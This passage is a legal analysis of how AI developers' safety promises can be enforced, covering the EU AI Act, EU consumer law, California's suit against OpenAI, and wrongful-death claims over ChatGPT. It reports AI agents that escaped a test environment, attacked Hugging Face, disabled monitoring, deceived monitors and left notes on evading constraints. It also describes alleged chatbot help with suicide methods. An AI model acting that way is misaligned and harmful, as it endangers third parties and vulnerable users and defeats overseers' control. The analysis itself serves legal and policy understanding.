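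The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information in response to a request. A developer that falsely told the Commission it had followed its framework could therefore be fined for that statement, even if the Commission never proved that the model was unsafe.

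Before ordering a developer to do anything, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with it. If the developer offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding, much as the FTC turns a company's promises into an order. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

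The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients and does not appear to have fined any model developer.

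Politics may affect how strictly the Commission enforces the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes a letter in which researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early. She also reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law.

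Members of the public have no formal way to start a case under Article 55. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's public complaint tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer, and people who work with a developer can report it anonymously. An ordinary subscriber would have to rely on consumer law, which the Act leaves intact.

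### When breaking a code misleads consumers

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under Article 6(2)(b), breaking a code of conduct that a company has agreed to follow is misleading if the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified", the company indicates in a commercial practice that it is bound by the code, and the breach is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

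Suppose a signatory says on its subscription page that it follows the EU's safety code for advanced AI, then launches a model without the full risk assessment the code requires.

The AI Code probably counts as a code of conduct under the directive, which defines one as a set of rules, not imposed by a member state's law, for traders who undertake to be bound by it. That definition applies even if a developer objects that the AI Act uses "code of conduct" for a different kind of document. Signing the Code was also voluntary, although the Code exists to help companies obey a law.

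The commitments to assess a model before release and to meet reporting deadlines are firm, and an investigator could check whether a company kept them. A promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" would probably fail the test of being firm and verifiable. "Appropriate" safeguards are harder to classify. The Code defines the word by reference to best practice and the state of the art, which a court could use as a standard, but experts could still dispute much of what that standard requires. The directive does not require that consumers be able to verify the commitment, which helps a claimant because the AI Office holds most of the evidence in confidence.

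The company must also have told its customers that it is bound, because a commercial practice has to be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Its signature and its name on the Commission's list are not enough. The subscription page clearly qualifies. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, in The Standard, quotes xAI's announcement that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the chapter. That announcement qualifies less clearly, since a court could see it as a statement about regulation. A brochure for hospitals would usually fall outside the directive, which protects consumers and not businesses, although some countries have extended parts of it to businesses.

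The hardest condition to meet is the effect on consumers. The directive covers decisions about whether to buy, pay for or keep a product. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that it also covers directly related decisions, such as entering a shop, so clicking through to a sign-up page might be enough. As under the FTC's deception test, a claimant does not have to find a customer who was misled. But the average consumer would be unlikely to cancel a chatbot subscription because a Model Report was a week late. Someone who chose the service for its advertised safety might well cancel on learning that the company had skipped the risk assessment.

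Good faith would probably not be a defence. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency advertised hotel rooms as exclusive after the hotels assured it that nobody else could book them. The Court of Justice held that a misleading claim is unfair even if the trader took reasonable care. That case concerned false information rather than a breach of a code of practice, but its reasoning seems to apply here too.

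The directive has a stricter rule for companies that falsely claim to have signed a code. It bans the claim outright, without any need to show an effect on consumers. Meta would break this rule by advertising itself as a signatory.

### A company with only its own framework

If Meta advertised its own safety framework and then broke it, Article 6(2)(b) would fit less well. Under the directive, a single trader can be responsible for drawing up a code, which suggests that a company's own rules might count. But the directive also defines a code as governing "traders who undertake to be bound", which sounds like rules that several companies share. The second reading seems more natural to most people, though the point is unsettled.

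If a court accepted the framework as a code, the other conditions would apply as they do to a signatory. The commitment would have to be firm and verifiable, such as a numerical threshold for withholding a model rather than a general commitment to responsible development. The company would also have to present itself to consumers as bound by the framework. Publishing a technical document for researchers without mentioning it in marketing would probably not be enough.

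A claimant could avoid the argument about codes by using Article 6(1), which prohibits false or deceptive information about a product's risks, its test results and the extent of the trader's commitments. If untrue, the statement "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" would be covered whether or not the company had signed anything. The claimant would still have to show that the statement was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

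The EU has a rule for environmental promises that has no equivalent for promises about AI safety. Since September 2026, a company that advertises its future environmental performance has needed clear, public and verifiable commitments, a realistic plan for meeting them, and regular checks by an independent expert.

### Who can enforce the consumer rule

Enforcement varies by country. In Italy, the competition authority investigates unfair practices and can impose fines of up to €10 million. Germany relies more on lawsuits by competitors and consumer associations. When national authorities act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

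The directive requires every country to let people or organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, go to court or complain to an authority. Mistral, which has signed the Code and bears the cost of following it, could in principle sue a rival that advertised its signature but ignored its commitments. Mistral would know better than most claimants what compliance involves, but would not have access to the rival's Model Reports.

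The Representative Actions Directive lets approved consumer groups seek court orders and compensation on behalf of many people, and it has covered the AI Act since July 2026. A group might therefore sue over a breach of Article 55, without relying on any advertisement, if it could show that the breach harmed or might harm consumers collectively. Compensation would be harder to obtain than an order because the Act does not give individuals a right to damages.

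Since 2022, consumers have had individual remedies for unfair practices. These include compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the right to end the contract. National law sets the details. A subscriber misled about safety testing might recover some fees, but the amount would rarely be enough on its own to justify a lawsuit.

No authority, competitor or consumer group seems to have used Article 6(2)(b) against an AI developer. The closest known action, an Italian investigation of DeepSeek that began in 2025, did not concern a broken safety commitment. The competition authority suspected that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts, and it closed the case after the company offered to improve its warnings.

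## California and four nonprofits sue on the public's behalf

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Both suits rely on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misdescribing its precautions. He can bring that claim without showing that anyone lost money, whereas the nonprofits have to show a loss of their own.

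### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests without the classifiers that block such activity in its public products, in an environment that should have had no connection to the internet. Agents running on the models escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) puts the number of agents at 700. In a letter to OpenAI that 14 other states signed, the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 hostile actions. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

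In Bonta's case, the state also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has referred to these as "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been trivial. OpenAI says it has found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, and the state says the company has not answered detailed questions about the other incidents.

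### The assurances California calls deceptive

The most specific accusation comes early in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it conducted its experimental testing under strict control and with constant oversight, but that it deliberately leaves out or removes protections when it experiments with models. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

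Bonta also calls OpenAI's broader promises about safety and security deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI has instead built models that disobey instructions, cheat on tasks, try to deceive their monitors and attack third parties. He also cites two OpenAI publications. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

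The remaining accusation is that OpenAI has misrepresented the extent of the problem. According to NPR, the figure of 80 is higher than any the company had disclosed publicly. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times, Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

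The assurance about control and oversight gives the state its best deception claim, because an investigator can compare it with monitoring logs from a particular week. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But OpenAI's exact words will matter. If it wrote that automated monitors ran during every test, and they did but nobody acted on the alerts, the statement was literally true, and the state would have to argue that it was still misleading.

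The October and November publications are weaker evidence than they first appear. They describe what OpenAI knew in the autumn, but the state has to show that earlier assurances were misleading when OpenAI made them. They also show that OpenAI was telling the public about its problems. If Bonta wins largely because of such disclosures, other developers may publish fewer of them.

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and the Civil Code section that lets public officers act against a nuisance, but not SB 53. Press accounts of the suit do not describe any claim that OpenAI broke a named framework, even though a watchdog had publicly accused the company of doing so. The suit also does not appear to rest on the safety commitments that OpenAI gave Bonta's office when the company restructured in 2025.

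The general law is probably just easier to use. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI's conduct fell within the act's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, and then argue about what OpenAI's framework required. The UCL requires neither. It also lacks SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, but its penalty for each violation is much lower. Bonta could still ask to add a claim under SB 53 if OpenAI's internal documents support one.

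### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

A business practice breaks the UCL if it is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a claimant needs only one of the three.

The "unlawful" branch covers practices that break another law. The obvious candidates here are the laws against unauthorised computer access, since the state accuses OpenAI of allowing its agents into other people's systems without permission.

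These laws are hard to apply here because they generally punish people who act knowingly. OpenAI would say that none of its staff knew the agents had reached Hugging Face, and the state alleges that the company missed the signs. A court might decide that a company that instructs agents to attack computers is responsible for their choice of targets, but criminal statutes do not usually apply that broadly. Public nuisance is a safer basis for the "unlawful" branch because it does not require OpenAI to have known about the particular break-in.

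California courts have never settled on one test of unfairness in consumer cases. Some judges weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Others ask whether it conflicts with a policy set by the legislature, and a few borrow the FTC's test of substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid. Hugging Face could not practically avoid an experiment it didn't know about, which helps the state under the FTC's test. SB 53 could help the state under the legislative policy test, even if OpenAI never broke it, because the legislature passed the act to make developers manage dangerous capabilities before they cause harm.

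The "fraudulent" branch is much wider than ordinary fraud, because the state only has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived. In a 1983 case about advertising sugary cereals to children, the California Supreme Court said that a claimant did not need to allege actual deception, reasonable reliance or damage. Bonta therefore doesn't have to find a subscriber who read about OpenAI's testing and believed it. He also doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to mislead, though such evidence could increase the penalty.

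### Public nuisance

California law defines a nuisance as anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property enough to interfere with people's enjoyment of life or property. The nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and judges decide whether it is unreasonable partly by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct.

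Bonta has some difficulty showing that enough people were affected. The July attack mainly damaged one company. The state can add the Australian websites and the other systems that agents entered, but most Californians noticed nothing. The state therefore relies heavily on possible future harm, such as attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. Courts can restrain a threatened nuisance before the worst harm occurs, but they want evidence that the harm is likely. OpenAI's records of the 80 cases would be the best evidence either way.

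The state says that the potential harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe* testing. The word "unsafe" matters because testing a model's hacking ability is itself a precaution. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends on such tests, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. Banning these tests would make it harder for OpenAI to find out which models are dangerous. Bonta asks for better precautions instead. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that he wants a court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments.

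Two earlier California cases tested whether companies are liable under nuisance law for how they promoted their products. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million. But in 2021 an Orange County judge rejected a nuisance claim against four makers of opioid painkillers, because the local governments suing them had not proved that misleading marketing led to inappropriate prescriptions.

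The attack on Hugging Face resulted from OpenAI's testing, not from its statements about safety. If OpenAI had written on its website that it tests models with the protections off and sometimes loses control of them, the deception claim would largely disappear, but the nuisance claim would be at least as strong. For the nuisance claim, OpenAI's published safety documents matter mainly as evidence of what the company knew. It had publicly rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cybersecurity before the attack, so it can hardly claim that nobody expected the model to be good at hacking.

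The nonprofits say that the companies have endangered public health and interfered with the use of property such as computer systems, and that these business practices breach the UCL. Like Bonta, who says that OpenAI's reassurances were false, they rely on the companies' own words. They quote warnings from the companies' leaders as evidence that the danger is real. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* mentions Dario Amodei's estimate that there is a one in four chance of AI going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's remark that the technology could destroy civilisation.

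The nonprofits' suit is less relevant to broken safety policies than the state's, because a developer could follow its framework perfectly and still lose to the nonprofits. They object that nobody can reliably control these systems. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, they allege that the companies know this.

### From Nike's factories to an organisation's wasted time

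Until 2004, the UCL let any person, including nonprofits like these, sue on behalf of the general public without showing any loss. The best-known case under that rule concerned promises about corporate responsibility much like those in a safety framework.

In the 1990s campaigners accused Nike of tolerating abuse and dangerous conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. It said that the workers were protected from physical and sexual abuse and that their pay and conditions complied with local wage, health and safety rules. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike, alleging that these statements were false. He relied partly on a leaked audit that Nike had commissioned, which found that workers at a Vietnamese factory were exposed to high levels of dangerous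 chemicals. Kasky did not claim to have bought Nike's shoes or believed its statements.

Nike argued that it was taking part in a political debate, in which the First Amendment protects even many false statements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) the California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three, holding that the statements were commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is misleading. The majority considered whether the speaker was engaged in commerce, whether the intended audience included likely customers or people who might influence them, and whether the statements were factual claims about the speaker's own products or operations. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the First Amendment question. Nike settled that year for $1.5 million, so no court ruled on whether its statements were false.

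Kasky could not bring the same case today, because in November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 64, which allows a private party to sue under the UCL only if it has "lost money or property" as a result of the unfair practice. Businesses had complained that lawyers were using the UCL to extract settlements from small firms, such as garages and restaurants, over minor breaches that had hurt nobody. Proposition 64 did not change the attorney general's powers, so Bonta can bring almost the same kind of case that Kasky brought.

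In a 2009 case about cigarette advertising, the California Supreme Court held that a private claimant suing over a misrepresentation must have relied on it. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), it let buyers sue over working locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A." because they would not have bought the locks without the label. A ChatGPT subscriber could make the same argument about an assurance of constant oversight, but only if they had read it and paid because of it.

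An organisation that never bought anything has to show a different kind of loss. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, relied on staff time when it sued the insurer Aetna over a threat to drop doctors who referred patients to providers outside its network. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and lobbying regulators. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that this time could count as lost money or property, because the association could have used it for something else.

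The court set limits to stop organisations from creating a loss at will. The organisation must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the time or money it counts as a loss must not have been spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it.

The four nonprofits are relying on this ruling. They are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Boston 25 News, they claim they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with threatened harms from each company's models.

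Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971, should have little trouble showing that its mission predates the dispute. It would also need records of the work it did in place of what it had planned, such as staff hours spent advising consumers about AI agents. The companies will say that the Alliance for Secure AI diverted nothing from its usual work, because it exists to warn the public about AI. One plaintiff with standing is usually enough for a case to continue, but the plaintiffs also need a loss caused by each defendant's conduct, so time spent on OpenAI's break-in would not give them a claim against Google.

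The choice of a state court was important because California courts do not have to follow the rule in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). In that case, the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot sue in federal court merely because it spent money opposing something the defendant did.

Even with standing, the nonprofits may not get the freeze they want on new models at five of the world's largest AI companies. California judges can decline to hear a UCL claim that would require them to settle complicated questions of economic policy. In 2001, for instance, an appeals court refused to rule under the UCL on how health plans shared financial risk with the doctors they paid, and left the matter to legislators and regulators. The freeze seems to give judges a much stronger reason to decline. The nonprofits would have a better chance with a narrower order, such as one against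 testing hacking agents without proper isolation.

### How OpenAI might defend its statements and its testing

Some of what OpenAI has published is too vague to support a deception claim. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes the company's statement that its "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". A court would almost certainly call this puffery. "Constant oversight" is less vague, because oversight that misses an escape for weeks is not constant in any ordinary sense. "Strict control" is in between, and OpenAI could say that the phrase describes its attitude to testing and doesn't guarantee that nothing will get out.

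OpenAI is also likely to raise the First Amendment, as Nike did. The California Supreme Court's test in *Kasky* favours the state, because OpenAI sells AI products, its statements about testing are factual claims about its own operations, and its readers include journalists and corporate buyers who influence other customers. But *Kasky* was a close decision, and Justice Stephen Breyer, who wanted the US Supreme Court to decide the case, thought Nike would probably have won. He was partly concerned that a private person who had suffered no harm could sue over what was in effect a political disagreement. Proposition 64 has ended such suits, and Bonta is a public official who answers to voters, so Breyer's objection has less force against him. In any case, the First Amendment would not protect the testing itself.

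OpenAI could also argue, as a developer might against the FTC, that it was not addressing consumers. That argument would be stronger under California's separate false advertising law, which is concerned with statements that help to sell something, but the state did not sue under that law. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*, against Hyundai and Kia, cites both laws, while the caption of the OpenAI complaint cites only the UCL. The state must still show under the "fraudulent" branch that OpenAI's likely audience would have been misled. An engineer who knows that developers routinely test models without their usual safeguards might not have been misled. A sales page that repeated the assurance would help the state, as it would the FTC.

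OpenAI will probably add that it has fixed the problem. In August it said it was creating more isolated test environments, restricting internet access, tightening control of model weights and spending more on chain-of-thought monitoring, the checking of the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A court order is meant to prevent future harm, so judges are reluctant to forbid something that has stopped and is unlikely to happen again. Bonta will cite OpenAI's later admission, in October, that internal agents could disable monitoring. Even if the judge believed the danger had passed, the state could still collect penalties for what happened in July.

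OpenAI has said publicly that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This is partly true, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked into systems they should not have entered. But rivals' similar failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI's statements about its own testing were true. On the nuisance claim, the argument could hurt OpenAI, because a company should expect a problem that the whole industry recognises. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but courts have long held that an entire industry can be careless.

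The argument is stronger about remedies. If a judge ordered OpenAI to stop certain tests but its rivals continued theirs, Californians might be only slightly safer. Myrow suggests that an order against OpenAI could still influence other developers by showing them what a California court expects.

Bonta's suit could also be useful even if he never wins an order. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Monitoring logs and internal messages would help anyone else suing OpenAI, although a settlement before trial might keep many of them private.

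### What counts as one violation

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The UCL does not define a violation, so the total depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as one.

| What the court counts | Number | One defendant | Both defendants |
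|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements about testing | 20 (assumed) | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Losses of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Agents in the July attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Hostile actions in the July attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |
| Californians misled | 1 million (assumed) | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

Counting violations by incident would make the total penalty negligible for OpenAI. A single violation of SB 53 could cost up to $1 million, as much as 400 violations of the UCL.

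Courts have often counted violations in deception cases by the number of people or communications involved. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the California Supreme Court held that the number of violations depended on how many people heard the false claims, not on how many separate false claims the salesmen made. In a later case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, a judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications and set the penalty at $1,250 for each, or nearly $344 million. An appeal court reduced this to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what sales staff said in some conversations.

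The state would need similar evidence against OpenAI. Johnson & Johnson's misleading leaflets came with its products, so the judge could estimate how many had reached doctors. Estimating how many Californians read a post about OpenAI's test environments would be harder. If web records showed 10,000 visits from California, the penalty might be $25 million per defendant, but it could reach billions if every new subscriber saw a page containing the statement.

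The judge could award less than the maximum. The UCL requires courts to consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and how much the defendant can afford. The constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits the amount. Very large awards are therefore unlikely unless the state can show that the false assurance reached many people and that OpenAI knew it was false.

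The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate, since OpenAI did not sell the July experiment to anyone. The state would have to show that inadequate testing saved money or brought a product to market sooner. The complaint's caption asks for penalties and court orders, not damages, although NPR reports that the state is seeking them.

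### The 15-state letter and the next steps

Other states had threatened action before California did. On August 3, 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states, including Iowa, Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. All 15 are Republicans, while Bonta is a Democrat. The 15 wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy, but did not name a particular statute or quote a safety promise the company had broken.

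They described the warning signs in more detail. Citing press reports, they wrote that an agent had left notes inside OpenAI's systems, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around the company's internal constraints. They added that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data. These reports could help show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. If accurate, they would also contradict any assurance of constant oversight.

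The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents, including any policy or protocol for making its tests safe and any complaint that more safeguards were needed. A company that destroys such documents after a warning like this risks court penalties if a lawsuit follows. The attorneys general also told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show it could run them responsibly. The letter could not compel OpenAI to stop the tests, which would require a court order.

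Florida, which signed the letter, was already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. The 15 states do not appear to have brought a joint case over Hugging Face. California opened its formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that developers had a legal responsibility to ensure their models did not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. He sued about six weeks later.

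Neither San Francisco case appears to have produced a ruling yet. Bonta promoted his suit in a newsletter later in the week he filed it, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, and OpenAI has so far responded in statements to the press. In the nonprofits' case, Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. Defendants in California's courts normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. The companies will probably first ask the court to dismiss the claims, and in the nonprofits' case the first dispute is likely to be whether diverted staff time is enough to let the nonprofits sue.

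## Injured users: the Raine family's suit and Florida's suit against OpenAI

California can pursue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without proving a physical injury. But people who blame ChatGPT for a death have to show that something OpenAI did wrong caused it, and that wrongdoing may or may not include departing from a published safety policy. The parents of a California teenager and the state of Florida have both cited OpenAI's own rules in their claims against it. No court appears to have decided yet whether those claims are sound.

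### The Raine family's claims

Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he wrote to it about his anxiety and later about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations afterwards and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August.

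In their *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed in October 2025, the Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

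The Raines bring seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, which makes a company liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. One concerns the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and the other concerns the lack of warnings. Two negligence claims also concern design and warnings but require proof that OpenAI was careless. A fifth claim, under the UCL, seeks a refund of Adam's subscription and changes such as age checks. The last two are a wrongful death claim, which covers the parents' own loss, and a "survival" action, which lets them bring the claims Adam could have brought if he had lived.

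The strict liability claims depend least on OpenAI's policies. In California a design is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. OpenAI's earlier rules could still help the Raines show that a safer design was feasible.

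They must also persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design rather than ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled, and the ruling does not bind California's courts.

### OpenAI's changing rules on self-harm

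OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. The Raines compare three versions of its rules on self-harm:

- From July 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.
- On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told it to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation".
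- On February 12, 2025, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section on taking extra care. The rules still said that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

The Raines describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The text they quote is narrower and might not have applied to a user who only wrote that they felt suicidal. It would more clearly have covered the practical help that the Raines say ChatGPT gave.

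The Raines mainly argue that ChatGPT followed its rules by keeping Adam talking. They could also argue that it broke them, because practical help for someone planning suicide would plainly "enable" self-harm. Blaming the rules makes the harm look like the result of a deliberate choice by OpenAI, which supports the family's demand for punitive damages. If the model broke its rules, the harm would look more like the result of a technical failure. But a breach might be easier to prove, since a jury could compare one published sentence with the chat logs.

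### The week of testing

The Raines also allege that OpenAI rushed its tests. They say that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and that OpenAI then compressed months of planned evaluation into a week. The family had already made this allegation in their first complaint (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The Raines add that OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted the process had been "squeezed", and that staff were dismayed to see the Preparedness Framework treated as an afterthought.

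A rushed test does not necessarily breach the framework. The Raines write that the framework required expert evaluation and outside auditors "for high-risk systems", but OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk overall. The version then in force allowed OpenAI to release medium-risk models. It covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and had no category for self-harm. The Raines would have to show that a week of testing was too short to support the rating, and that a different rating would have changed what happened to Adam.

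The Raines have better evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published new results showing that GPT-4o scored 100% on a single-prompt test of self-harm instructions but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". The post does not establish when OpenAI learned this. If it knew before April 2025, the failure-to-warn claim becomes much stronger.

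### OpenAI's defence and the coordinated cases

OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Asianet Newsable, it argued in its answer that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him towards help more than 100 times. It relies on its terms of service too. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its argument that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" of the product.

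The court rulings so far are mostly procedural. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate suits against OpenAI from several California counties. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 suits, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13. According to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, a legal group, the judge found that the suits raised common questions and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and shared legal issues, but it does not indicate who should win. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

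### Florida's ten counts

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. His office called it the first such suit by a state. Florida prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts. Four rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and accuse OpenAI of unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, and of collecting children's data without parental consent. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The act allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, four times the UCL's maximum. A company acts wilfully under the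 act if it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which a court would probably treat as puffery. A social media post claiming that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific. "By default" suggests that the protections work without a parent doing anything. Florida alleges that the free version has no age check and that parents receive alerts only if they link their account to their child's, and then only in limited situations. OpenAI could reply that by saying "helps" it promised some protection but did not guarantee safety.

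Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. It repeats the Raines' allegation about one week of tests and the Preparedness Framework, often in nearly the same words. But none of the advertisements it quotes mentions testing, so the state still needs to identify what OpenAI told consumers about it. Florida also doesn't include Ikner in its list of people who used GPT-4o. Unless he used that model, the rushed tests have little to do with the shooting.

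The fraud count has further gaps. Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but fraud requires more than carelessness. The state says consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances but does not identify any who did. It also gives no date for the post about teenagers, and nobody can have relied on a statement published after their injury. These gaps matter less for the deception count, where the state only has to show that reasonable consumers were likely to be misled.

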